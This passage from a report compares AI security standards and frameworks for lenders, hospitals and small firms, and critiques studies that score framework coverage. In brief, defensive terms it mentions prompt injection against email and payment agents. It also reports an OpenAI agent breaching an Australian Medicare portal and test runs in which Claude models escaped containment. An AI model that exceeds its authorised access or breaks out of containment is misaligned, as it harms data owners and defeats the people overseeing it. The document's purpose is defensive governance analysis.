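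EN 18286 is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a way to show conformity with Article 17 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new rules, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. Its exact legal effect is unclear because the European Commission, in its standardisation request, describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17. A provider should therefore read the October decision before assuming that the burden of proof has shifted.

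The name "European Standard" is not enough to create this presumption. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation for ETSI EN 304 223 in its entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A company that follows the standard may have good security, but it can't use the standard to shift the burden of proof under the AI Act.

A contract can make voluntary guidance binding. ETSI encourages this in EN 304 223, under which a company that works with an outside provider "shall" investigate it and "should" ensure that it follows the standard. The lender also has a practical reason to use a contract, because ETSI requires it to tell users before a model is updated, and it can do so only if its supplier gives it notice. Public buyers use contracts in the same way. Since October 2014, the UK government has required suppliers for some contracts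 to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security controls.

Supervisors can make a voluntary document hard to avoid by using it themselves. In 2015, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, told banks that they did not have to complete a new cybersecurity assessment tool but that its examiners would use it when assessing them.

Insurers can make a recommended control a condition of cover, even when no law requires it. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. International Control Services, which had suffered a ransomware attack, agreed to the cancellation. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, also links certification to insurance.

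Courts may consult industry practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, but they need not accept it as sufficient. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard equipment. If the lender leaked customer files, proof that it had followed ISO/IEC 27090 would probably help its defence, but a court could still ask why it had omitted a cheap safeguard like the gateway.

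Legislators can give a framework more weight in court. Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI RMF as a basis for a defence. According to Dhiman, Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026, so a company that adopted either framework mainly for this protection would have to check whether it was still protected.

### A supplier with one large customer

Suppose a firm with 30 employees makes the software for the lender's search index and earns 60% of its revenue from the lender. The lender will renew the contract only if the firm conforms to EN 304 223. No law requires the firm to agree, and no authority can fine it for refusing. But the firm would lose most of its revenue if it refused, so in practice it has little choice.

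The standard is still legally voluntary, but the firm has now promised in its contract to follow it. If the firm ignores a provision, the lender could end the contract or claim damages, whereas before signing the same omission would have broken no promise. Someone outside the contract who was harmed by the software would generally need some other legal basis for a claim.

The lender would have much less success with the company that supplies its language model. If the lender accounts for a tiny fraction of that company's revenue, the supplier can refuse the clause and offer its usual terms. The same sentence in EN 304 223 would then bind a small software firm but not the much larger company whose model creates the risk of prompt injection. Because ETSI wrote "should", the lender can still conform to the standard after the model supplier refuses. It does have to investigate that supplier,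 and it may have to rely more on safeguards it controls.

The small firm should also negotiate the wording. A promise to "comply with EN 304 223" leaves open whether the recommendations count, which version applies, and who decides whether the firm has complied. A promise to meet the "shall" provisions of version 2.1.1 that apply to Developers, with an annual assessment by an agreed assessor, would settle most of these questions. A clause requiring compliance with ISO/IEC 27090 would be harder to fix because that standard contains only advice, and the two companies would first have to write the requirements themselves.

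## Frameworks for finance and health care

A single lender can do little when a large model supplier refuses its contract terms, but a supplier would find it harder to refuse a whole industry, which is one reason for sectors to write their own frameworks. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) includes sample contract clauses and questions for AI vendors, so a rural hospital can ask for the same things as a large one. The council is the US health sector's counterpart to the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council.

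### What differs between sectors

Banks and hospitals are already regulated, so they need to know how AI controls fit the rules they follow. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) lists federal privacy law, rules on medical devices, quality reporting and state licensing among the requirements for health care organisations. A framework written for every industry cannot cover all of these.

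Finance and health care face largely the same attacks on AI systems, but the harms and the authorities involved differ. An altered clinical model can injure a patient, whereas an altered credit model can deny people loans unlawfully. The health council argues that AI governance in health care "differs fundamentally" from governance in other sectors because medical decisions can be matters of life and death. This is only partly true for security. Hidden text in an email can manipulate AI assistants at both hospitals and lenders, and the council's own guide links OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications to health care controls in an appendix.

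Firms in one sector also tend to depend on the same suppliers. The Cyber Risk Institute (CRI), a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, raised this with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The CRI's *Response to Consultation* warns that the failure of one widely used model could affect banking, insurance and asset management at once. A framework for individual firms can't solve this problem, because a lender can plan for a failure at its supplier but can't influence how many other firms rely on the same model.

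Finally, organisations in each sector want a common vocabulary. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector* attributes some of the difficulty in supervising AI to inconsistent terms, and announces an AI Lexicon for financial firms, regulators and technology providers. The health council has its own AI glossary. These glossaries help people within each sector, but a company that sells the same model to banks and hospitals has to reconcile the two.

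### The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

CRI developed the finance framework with more than 100 financial institutions, and the Treasury released it on 19 February 2026. It is free and has four parts, which KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes. KPMG helped write the framework and sells advice on using it.

| Part | What a firm does with it |
|---|---|
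| AI Adoption Stage Questionnaire | Works out how far it has adopted AI |
| Risk and Control Matrix | Finds the risks and control objectives for its stage |
| Guidebook | Learns how to use the questionnaire and the matrix |
| Control Objective Reference Guide | Looks up sample controls and evidence for each objective |

The framework builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has three levels: functions, categories and subcategories. CRI added a fourth level of 230 control objectives, usually three to five for each subcategory. Govern has 81 of them, Map 47, Measure 59 and Manage 43. One branch looks like this:

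| Level | Identifier | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Function | GV | The organisation has a culture of risk management |
| Category | GV-1 | Its policies and practices for AI risks are in place, transparent and effective |
| Subcategory | GV-1.1 | It understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI |
| Control objective | GV-1.1.1 | It identifies and monitors the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply, and builds them into its policies, procedures and operations |

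GV-1.1.1 also mentions updating documents, adjusting working practices and checking that the organisation still complies as requirements change. If a new state law required the lender to tell customers when an AI system had written an email, the lender could show an assessor its amended AI policy, the notice added to the assistant's emails, and a record of someone checking a sample of sent emails for the notice. The policy alone would be weak evidence, because the lender could have amended it without changing the assistant.

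The reference guide offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence for every objective, a total of 1,150 sample controls. KPMG warns that following the examples will not necessarily satisfy a regulator or auditor, and advises firms to weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it.

### How much of it concerns security

Like the NIST framework it extends, CRI's framework covers much more than security. CRI links each objective to one main principle from NIST's list of seven, which includes "secure and resilient" as well as fairness, privacy and explainability. A security team that filtered the matrix by "secure and resilient" would miss some relevant objectives, because several principles may apply to one objective, as KPMG acknowledges. Under objective GV-6.1.1, for example, firms should evaluate outside AI technology on security, privacy, due diligence and contracting.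 This matters for security even if CRI has filed it under another principle.

The available examples suggest that the framework is better at assigning responsibility than at specifying technical limits. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) identifies the objectives that matter for a hypothetical bank with a customer chatbot and staff access to ChatGPT, including supplier selection, service agreements, performance monitoring, incident response, an acceptable use policy and human supervision. The bank needs all of these, but it would probably still need a technical checklist like OWASP's AISVS to limit who the assistant can send messages to.

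CRI intends the framework to be used alongside others, and has linked it to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and to its own CRI Profile, which covers cybersecurity for financial firms more generally. A bank that already uses the profile can therefore add the AI objectives to its existing assessments.

### Voluntary, but probably hard to ignore

Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) states that implementing the framework is not mandatory, though FTI Consulting compares it to a "new regulatory sheriff". The law firm ZwillGen calls the framework non-binding "soft law" but expects it to become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026).

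In *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, Mushahwar and Rippe (2026) expect examiners to ask where a firm has implemented each control, who owns it, which system enforces it and what shows that it works. They argue that a firm whose answers are in "a policy binder rather than in a system log" will find its position harder to defend. This is a prediction by lawyers who advise financial firms, and they cite no examination in which it has happened. It is plausible because examiners already use similar spreadsheets for ordinary cybersecurity.

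KPMG lists SR 11-7, US guidance on the risks of financial models, among the framework's references. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI until they issue something separate. If so, that reference was out of date within two months. Banks with AI agents would also have more reason to use the framework, since the main guidance on model risk would not cover those systems.

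### Four stages of adoption

A firm that uses little AI doesn't have to work through all 230 objectives. The questionnaire covers six subjects: governance, the effect of AI on the business, how the firm deploys AI, its use of outside AI, its goals, and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place the firm in one of four stages, and each stage includes the objectives of the stages before it. The descriptions in the table come from KPMG and the numbers come from FTI Consulting. KPMG confirms the first and last numbers.

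| Stage | Typical use of AI | Objectives | Added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | AI plays no part in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | AI does non-critical tasks, does not face outsiders and does not handle sensitive data | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes but not critical business decisions; the firm has no internal models | 193 | 67 |
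| Embedded | AI works autonomously in critical functions, with sensitive data or internal models | 230 | 37 |

The number of objectives increases most when a firm starts using AI for a few minor tasks, which multiplies the number by six. Moving to the most advanced stage adds relatively few.

According to FTI Consulting, a firm starts with the Embedded stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any of the six statements applies. One statement is therefore enough to put a firm in a high stage, even if the other five do not apply. The rule is cautious because several harmless uses of AI cannot offset a dangerous one.

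But the firm first has to know what AI it uses. KPMG's plan for adopting the framework goes straight from forming a working group to completing the questionnaire. FTI Consulting points out that this is circular, because the framework itself requires firms to build an inventory of AI systems (GV-1.6), but a firm can't answer the questionnaire reliably without one. In its example, a bank knows about the chatbot it bought but not whether employees are using ChatGPT to summarise loan applications. FTI Consulting recommends making a basic inventory first and choosing the higher stage when in doubt. It sells help with such work, but the advice is sound, since a firm that chooses too low a stage may never look at the objectives it needs.

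### The lender's stage

Before it had the assistant, the lender used no AI and would have been in the Initial stage. The assistant handles sensitive files and writes to customers, which rules out the Minimal stage and puts the lender in at least the Evolving stage. This single system raises the lender's number of objectives from 21 to 193.

It is less clear whether the lender belongs in the Embedded stage. The lender has no internal models, and the assistant does not decide who gets a loan. But the assistant chooses which customer data to put in an email and sends it without approval. If this counts as an autonomous decision with sensitive data, the lender is Embedded and all 230 objectives apply. That is the better reading, because the assistant could cause a serious leak this way. The lender could still record that an objective about building models does not apply, and explain why.

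For many of the 209 objectives that the new stage adds, the lender has to extend an existing control to the assistant, such as its supplier reviews or incident response plan. Others require new work, such as a policy on how people supervise AI (GV-3.2.1) and an initial examination of the assistant's privacy risks (Measure 2.10.1).

If the lender had loan officers approve every email, it could argue for the Evolving stage and have 37 fewer objectives to meet. The assistant would also be safer. But the lender might be tempted to describe an approval step in the questionnaire that doesn't happen in practice. If a loan officer approves 200 emails an hour without reading them, the assistant is still effectively acting autonomously.

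### FINOS and its open catalogue

FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, brings together banks and technology companies to develop shared software. Its AI Governance Framework is more like a technical catalogue than CRI's. It lists risks of using AI in financial services, including prompt injection, and links them to mitigations that prevent or detect them. Contributors develop the framework in a public repository, and it refers to other frameworks such as OWASP's lists.

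The lender's managers could use CRI's matrix to see which responsibilities they have to assign, and its engineers could use FINOS's catalogue to choose safeguards for the assistant. FINOS does not sort its material by a firm's stage of adoption, so engineers start from the system they are building.

### Two guides for health care

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's third-party guide, dated April 2026, covers buying AI from outside vendors, and its governance guide, dated May 2026, covers managing the security of AI across an organisation. Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells risk management software to health care organisations, co-led both guides with people from the health sector. A Google employee also co-led the governance guide.

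Both guides divide the work into phases but number them differently. The table lists the phases of the third-party guide and those that the governance guide uses to assign responsibilities.

| Phase | Third-party guide | Governance guide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Justify the use of AI | – |
| 1 | Evaluate the vendor | Set strategy, policy and governance structure |
| 2 | Negotiate the contract | Find existing AI systems and classify their risks |
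| 3 | Install the system and train staff | Justify, buy and contract for a system |
| 4 | Monitor its performance | Develop and validate it |
| 5 | Respond to incidents | Deploy it and manage changes |
| 6 | Retire or replace it | Monitor its performance |
| 7 | – | Update and patch it |
| 8 | – | Respond to incidents |
| 9 | – | Retire it |

A hospital that uses both guides should refer to each phase by name as well as number, because phase 3 involves signing a contract in one guide and installing the system in the other.

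Each guide also has a RACI table, which shows who does each task (responsible), who answers for the result (accountable), whom to consult and whom to inform. These tables are especially useful in hospitals, where different departments may own different AI tools. If the radiology department bought a tool and the IT department installs its updates, each may assume that the other checks whether an update has changed the tool's results.

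In phase 0 of the third-party guide, a hospital decides whether it needs AI at all. It describes the problem, considers solutions without AI, and gives the proposed system one of four impact levels:

- Low: errors are easy to notice and do not affect patient care, as with email autocomplete.
- Medium: AI supports a decision, but a person reviews every output, as with tools that help staff assign billing codes.
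- High: AI substantially influences important decisions, as with automated recommendations for medication doses.
- Critical: AI may act almost or entirely alone where patients could die or the whole organisation could suffer, as with software that controls a ventilator.

These levels suit clinical systems better than office ones. A hospital might use an assistant like the lender's to answer patients' routine letters. Its mistakes would rarely affect treatment, so an assessor might rate it low or medium. But if the assistant were tricked, it could email patients' records to a stranger. To address this risk, the guide has hospitals categorise data sensitivity separately. A hospital that used only the impact level to decide how closely to examine a system could miss the risk.

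The third-party guide also excludes AI applications that an organisation develops itself. If the hospital had built its assistant on a rented model, as the lender did, the guide would help with the model supplier but not with the hospital's own application. For that, the hospital would need the governance guide, which covers incident response, AI agents and identities for AI systems.

The governance guide is voluntary, but many of its sentences use "must". The health council explains that "must" marks a baseline requirement, and asks organisations that adopt the guide to turn these sentences into enforceable internal rules. A hospital can therefore lawfully ignore the guide, but once it has adopted those rules, an internal auditor can check whether staff follow them.

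### Maturity is not the same as adoption

An organisation's maturity is how dependably it does its security work. A mature organisation follows a routine, so the results don't depend on who does the work, and it measures those results and corrects problems. Maturity can vary within one company. The lender has long reviewed its suppliers every year, but its testing of the assistant's email filter is immature if it depends on one engineer having a free afternoon.

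FTI Consulting misleadingly calls the four adoption stages "maturity levels". A firm that gave every employee an unrestricted AI agent could move from Initial to Embedded without becoming more mature. The most dangerous combination is high adoption with low maturity, and a single scale for both would not show it.

The health council's governance guide separates maturity from AI autonomy, which is how far a system acts on its own. It has a maturity model in one appendix and a five-level autonomy scale in another. It advises boards to decide the highest level of autonomy they will allow in clinical decisions without being specifically notified. A hospital with mature security might reasonably accept a higher level than one just starting, but it would have to make that decision openly.

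Maturity models can also cover a narrow subject. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports on one for identity controls against malicious use of generative AI, such as a criminal impersonating a customer. A bank could be mature in this area and still have little experience controlling its own AI agents.

### A small firm with one powerful agent

A mortgage broker with eight employees might use no AI except one agent, which reads clients' payslips and bank statements, submits applications to lenders, and pays valuation fees from the firm's account. The owner might think of the firm as a beginner and expect to need only the objectives for an early stage.

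If the owner answers the questionnaire as FTI Consulting describes, he should find that his firm is past the Minimal stage. The agent handles sensitive data and deals with outsiders, which rules out Minimal, and it makes payments on its own, which points to Embedded. But KPMG's stage descriptions also partly support the owner's view, because they describe Embedded firms as having integrated AI widely and place "isolated AI apps" in the Minimal stage. If he chose the stage that sounded most like his firm overall, he would have 126 objectives to consider instead of 230. He could then postpone the later ones, as the framework is designed to let early-stage firms do.

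There are good reasons not to give small firms the whole list. All 230 objectives would come to almost 29 for each of the broker's eight employees. CRI praises proportionality, which means matching requirements to a firm's size and risks, because it keeps small institutions from being "crushed by compliance costs". American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* makes a similar point, that banks need not spend resources on controls that do not yet apply to them. A shorter list can also improve security, because eight people who try to document everything may have no time left to check what the agent can do, and an owner who sees an impossible list may ignore the framework altogether.

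The objection is that stages describe firms rather than the systems attackers exploit. A fraudster who deceives the broker's agent can steal the same amount whether the firm has one agent or 50. The firm's small size may even make the theft easier, because nobody watches the payments full-time. The stage can also become outdated. If the owner completed the questionnaire when the agent could only draft applications, and the vendor later added the payment tool, the old stage would still be on file.

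The health council's governance guide has a better rule for this case. It lets hospitals with fewer than 200 beds give AI oversight to an existing committee, and suggests they may need a separate one only above a threshold they set themselves. The example it gives is five or more active AI systems, or any single system with high or critical risk, so one powerful agent would be enough to meet it. Some duties apply regardless of size, such as involving a security officer in decisions that affect cybersecurity.

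The same approach would work for the broker. Administration can depend on the firm's size, so its AI inventory could be a single line and its AI policy a single page. But the limits on the agent should depend on what it can do. The owner could restrict payments to a list of approved valuers, set a daily maximum, give the agent its own login, and make sure someone knows how to switch it off. These safeguards need no committee, and a low adoption stage would not justify postponing them.

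If the broker sends applications to the lender, the lender has an interest in this too. To judge the risk, it could ask what the agent can read, whom it can write to, and how much it can pay without a person's approval. It would learn little about the risk from the broker's adoption stage.

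## How the frameworks differ in scope and maturity

The lender could by now have more than a dozen documents, far more than it could follow at once. To choose between them, it needs to know each one's scope (what it covers) and maturity (how finished and checkable it is).

### Five dimensions of scope

- Assets: the things to protect, such as training data, model weights, retrieved documents or an agent's tools.
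- Life-cycle stages: from collecting data, through training and use, to retirement.
- Actors: the people or companies that receive duties or advice, such as model suppliers or hospital boards.
- Kinds of AI system: predictive models, language models, agents, or all of them.
- Harms: attacks alone, or also bias, privacy violations and mistakes.

A framework can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, applies to every kind of AI system but mainly covers an organisation's processes. Calling a framework "comprehensive" therefore means little unless its publisher says in what respect. The table lists the features that determine each document's scope.

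| Framework | Assets and stages | Actors | Kinds of AI | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Mostly the application in use; two entries, on supply chain and poisoning, reach back to development | Teams that build applications | Software that relies on language models | Mostly attacks; Misinformation also covers a model's own errors |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Tools, credentials, memory and messages between agents | Teams that build or run agents | Agents only | Mostly attacks; Rogue Agents may go further |
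| MITRE ATLAS | Every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to data theft | Testers and defenders | All; each technique lists the systems it applies to | Attacks only |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Threats during development and use | Anyone securing AI | All | Security threats |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Six layers, from physical sites to data; preparation to retirement | Five roles along the supply chain | Mainly AI in the cloud | Security, privacy and bias |
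| CoSAI Risk Map | Data, infrastructure, model and application | Two main personas | All, including agents | Security risks |
| OWASP AISVS | 12 chapters, from training data to monitoring | Assessors and the teams they assess | AI applications, including agents | Security; it leaves out governance |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | All 106 outcomes of a general security programme | Buyers and developers, without separate labels | An organisation's own AI, AI for defence and attackers' AI | Cybersecurity |
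| NIST overlays | Controls for a system and its data | Organisations that use SP 800-53 | Predictive AI so far; five uses planned | Security |
| NIST AI RMF | Risks throughout an AI system's life | The whole organisation | All | Security, fairness, privacy and reliability |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies and processes more than machines | The organisation seeking a certificate | All systems it places in scope | Any serious effect on people |
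| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks, mapped to assets and stages | Organisations that want advice | All | Deliberate attacks; it largely ignores accidents and insiders |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Staff training to disposal of data and models | Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians, among others | All | Security |
| CRI finance framework | A firm's governance and use of AI | Financial firms, by adoption stage | All | Seven principles, including fairness and security |
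| Health governance guide | Strategy and purchase to retirement | Named roles in a hospital | Clinical and office systems | Mainly cybersecurity, with patient safety |

Ken Huang's *A Look at the New AI Control Frameworks from NIST and CSA* (2025) also compares the frameworks by intended reader. NIST's overlays are for organisations that already follow NIST, and CSA's matrix is for those that build and run AI in the cloud. Huang, who co-chaired the group behind the matrix, considers the two complementary. The lender rents a hosted model and does not use SP 800-53, so the matrix suits it better.

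Broader frameworks are often less detailed. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of a rug pull, in which a tool changes its behaviour after someone has approved it. It falls under several entries in OWASP's agentic list but matches none exactly. NIST's AI RMF is broader still and doesn't list individual threats, so an engineer could not use it to classify the attack.

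### Signs of a mature document

People can rely on a mature document to stay reasonably stable, and they can check whether they have met it. A reader can look for six signs without having to judge the security advice itself:

- Status: the text is final, not a draft.
- Revisions: the publisher has corrected it after people used it.
- Wording: two assessors would usually agree on whether an organisation meets it.
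- Guidance for assessors: it explains what evidence to ask for.
- Published users: outsiders can find certificates or named organisations that apply it.
- Process for change: versions have numbers, and readers can comment on new ones.

These signs concern only the document. A firm's adoption stage, and how dependably it does its own security work, are separate matters.

The number of revisions is the hardest sign of maturity to interpret. NIST's AI RMF is still at version 1.0. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that NIST finished it before agents with lasting memory and tools were in wide use, so the lack of revisions partly reflects the framework's age, though it could also mean that nothing needed fixing. OWASP's AI Exchange changes continuously, which could mean that it is unsettled or that it is being kept up to date.

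The ranking below covers documents that contain controls, requirements or advice. It gives most weight to testable wording and guidance for assessors, because the lender wants outsiders to be able to check its claims.

| Rank | Document | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Final since 2023; accredited bodies certify organisations; national bodies vote on changes | First edition; a certificate covers processes, not a particular system |
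| 2 | CSA AI Controls Matrix | Revised after release; auditing guidelines and a questionnaire | Vague objectives, an editing error in the guidelines, and renumbered entries |
| 3 | ETSI EN 304 223 | Separates "shall" from "should"; has a companion specification for assessments | Only a year old |
| 4 | OWASP AISVS | The most testable wording; locked versions | First stable version; no rules on who may audit |
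| 5 | CRI finance framework | Sample evidence for all 230 objectives | First edition; one of its main references soon went out of date |
| 6 | NIST AI RMF | Final since 2023; other frameworks build on it | Few statements that an assessor could pass or fail |
| 7 | ISO/IEC 27090 | Final, after years of committee work | Advice only; published in October 2026 |
| 8 | NIST Cyber AI Profile | Two workshops and more than 1,400 comments | Preliminary draft; its priorities may disappear |
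| 9 | NIST overlays | Build on a mature catalogue | An outline with 11 worked examples |

A lender that cared more about stability than testing would rank the AI RMF higher. The order of the top three is also debatable, since the matrix has far more technical content than ISO/IEC 42001.

Threat lists need a separate ranking because they contain no requirements to test. ATLAS ranks first, with six years of history, numbered monthly releases and an evidence rating for each technique. The LLM list is in its third edition and the agentic list is in its first. In December 2025, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticised ATLAS for gaps in its coverage of agents and for relying on documented attacks instead of covering possible future ones. MITRE has since added dozens of techniques, mostly on agents and language models, so its process for change works. ATLAS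 still relies on past attacks, which is necessary for good evidence.

A broad framework can therefore be less mature than a narrow one. The Cyber AI Profile covers an organisation's whole security programme as well as attackers' use of AI, but it is still a draft. ATLAS covers only attacks, but a tester can rely on its identifiers and look up a case for many of them. If the lender wants to limit whom its assistant can email, a mature standard on management processes, such as ISO/IEC 42001, is no more useful than a draft on the right subject.

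### Attempts to measure the gaps

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) tries to measure the security weaknesses in three documents that organisations sometimes use as security guides: NIST's AI RMF, a data protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read them line by line and recorded each "security concern", meaning a recommendation that could weaken security if followed as written. One example was the AI RMF's undefined phrase "acceptable limits".

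The researchers found 136 concerns: 78 in the AI RMF, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and four industry experts checked a subset weighted towards the most serious concerns. They concluded that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks "unaddressed", ALTAI 75% and the ICO toolkit 80%.

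The formula behind these percentages does not measure that:

gap percentage = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100

Every concern on the list is a flaw that the researchers found in the text, so all of them are unaddressed by definition. The percentage is only the share they considered serious. An empty document would have no concerns, and adding 78 vague but harmless sentences to the NIST AI RMF would halve its percentage, which would count as an improvement.

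The figures are also inconsistent. The paper's text counts 49 high or extremely high concerns among the AI RMF's 78, which is 63%, but its discussion section gives 56.41%. The same calculation gives 63% for the ICO toolkit and 61% for ALTAI, so the differences the paper reports between the three documents almost disappear. The incidents used to illustrate the concerns are weak evidence too. One is Cloudbleed, a data leak at the internet company Cloudflare in 2017, six years before NIST published the framework. The individual concerns are still useful. For example, a lender applying the phrase "acceptable limits" does need to write down a limit.

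A newer study covers more frameworks. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 frameworks against threats to systems in which several agents work together. They wrote a technical description of such systems, had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 threats, and asked a certified specialist in agents to review the results. They then grouped the threats into 193 items and gave each framework 1 point per item for minimal guidance, 2 for indirect coverage and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. "Coverage" is the share of items on which a framework scored at least 2 points.

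| Framework | Coverage | Direct mitigation only |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Department of Defense generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| NIST AI RMF | 48.7% | Not stated |

Most of the coverage is indirect guidance. OWASP covers 126 items, but only 28 of them with a direct mitigation. If only direct mitigations are counted, ATLAS moves ahead of the defence toolkit. The OWASP entry is also a suite of five documents, which gives it an advantage over single documents.

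The choice of threats matters even more, because Nguyen and colleagues instructed the AI model to explain how each threat differed from those NIST had already documented. This largely removed NIST's strongest subjects before they graded its framework, which was sensible for finding new threats but unfair as a comparison. The selection also makes the results less relevant to the lender, which has a single agent. All 193 items count equally, however likely or harmful they are, and one is a catch-all category called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks".

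According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any category of threat. This cannot be right, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover more than half of at least one category. The claim probably refers to averages across all 16 frameworks. The study also names the three "most mature" frameworks, but it calculates maturity from the same item scores (60% from the average, 40% from coverage), so a first draft with a specific mitigation for every threat would get the maximum maturity score.

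Coverage figures depend on which threats a study counts, so two studies can report different figures for OWASP and both be correct. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 defences with threats to the Model Context Protocol and finds that none covers more than 34% of them. Its OWASP entry covers 17%, while OWASP's agent documents cover 65.3% in the other study.

Researchers who propose their own framework also tend to choose criteria that it meets. Huang and colleagues rate dependence on the assessor as high for the AI RMF, moderate for ATLAS and low only for their own method. These ratings are plausible, although their method also depends on people's choices.

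### Three incidents

Instead of scoring a whole framework, an assessor can take one event and check whether the framework lists it, offers a control against it, and makes someone responsible for that control.

| Event | Has an entry | Offers a control | Assigns an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use Binance's internal AI tool | OWASP's agentic list, ATLAS | AI Controls Matrix, AISVS, ETSI EN 304 223 | AI Controls Matrix, ETSI EN 304 223 |
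| An OpenAI agent breaches a Medicare portal | OWASP's agentic list, on one reading | AI Controls Matrix | AI Controls Matrix, for the agent's operator only |
| A state steals model weights | ATLAS, AI Exchange, AI Controls Matrix, Risk Map, ISO/IEC 27090 | AI Controls Matrix, AI Exchange, Risk Map | AI Controls Matrix, Risk Map |

In October 2026, thieves took more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). According to Binance, a tampered developer download, a fake recruitment process and internal AI tools helped the attackers reach its wallet engineers' devices (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*).

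The right entry in OWASP's agentic list depends on how the attackers used the AI tools. If they planted text that deceived a model, the entry is Agent Goal Hijack. If they logged in with stolen credentials, it is Identity and Privilege Abuse, and the model may have worked as its developers intended. A filter for malicious prompts could help only in the first case, while limits on what the tool can reach, as under IAM-18 in CSA's matrix, would help in both. Under the matrix, Binance would be responsible as Application Provider if it built the tool itself.

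The fake recruitment and the tampered download are older techniques that a list of AI threats does little to address. CSA's matrix covers much of this attack because it includes many ordinary security controls, even though they seem out of place in an AI catalogue. A company that had adopted only the matrix's AI-specific objectives would have been prepared for just one part of the months-long campaign.

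An organisation does not have to use AI to be harmed by it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of this until September. The portal's owner fits none of CSA's five roles, since it neither supplied nor bought the agent. A general framework such as NIST's CSF would suit it better. The Cyber AI Profile's Thwart area adds advice on attackers who use AI, which would help even if no human attacker directed the agent.

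For OpenAI, the closest control in the matrix is AIS-11, which calls for security boundaries around agents. It is hard to show that a boundary holds. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could plausibly have reached the internet, and found three containment failures. If each failure was in a separate run, that is about one in 47,000, and an auditor who examined 100 random runs would have had about a 0.2% chance of seeing any. Security boundaries also don't address the delay in telling the Australian government. Someone at the agent's operator has to be responsible for warning outsiders.

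### Theft of weights and RAND's security levels

Several frameworks cover model theft, although OWASP's 2026 LLM list has no separate entry for it. The Model Security domain in CSA's matrix helps less than its name suggests, because checksums and signatures reveal changes to a model file but don't detect copying. The relevant controls cover access, encryption and monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues describe more specific advice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency and its partners published in 2024. The advice includes access controls for weights and hardware-protected storage.

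These documents rarely specify how strong an attacker the controls must withstand. A start-up worried about a lone hacker and a leading laboratory worried about a foreign intelligence service could both truthfully report that they encrypt their weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, addresses this by defining five security levels according to the attackers that a system can probably stop.

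| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level attackers | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
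| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

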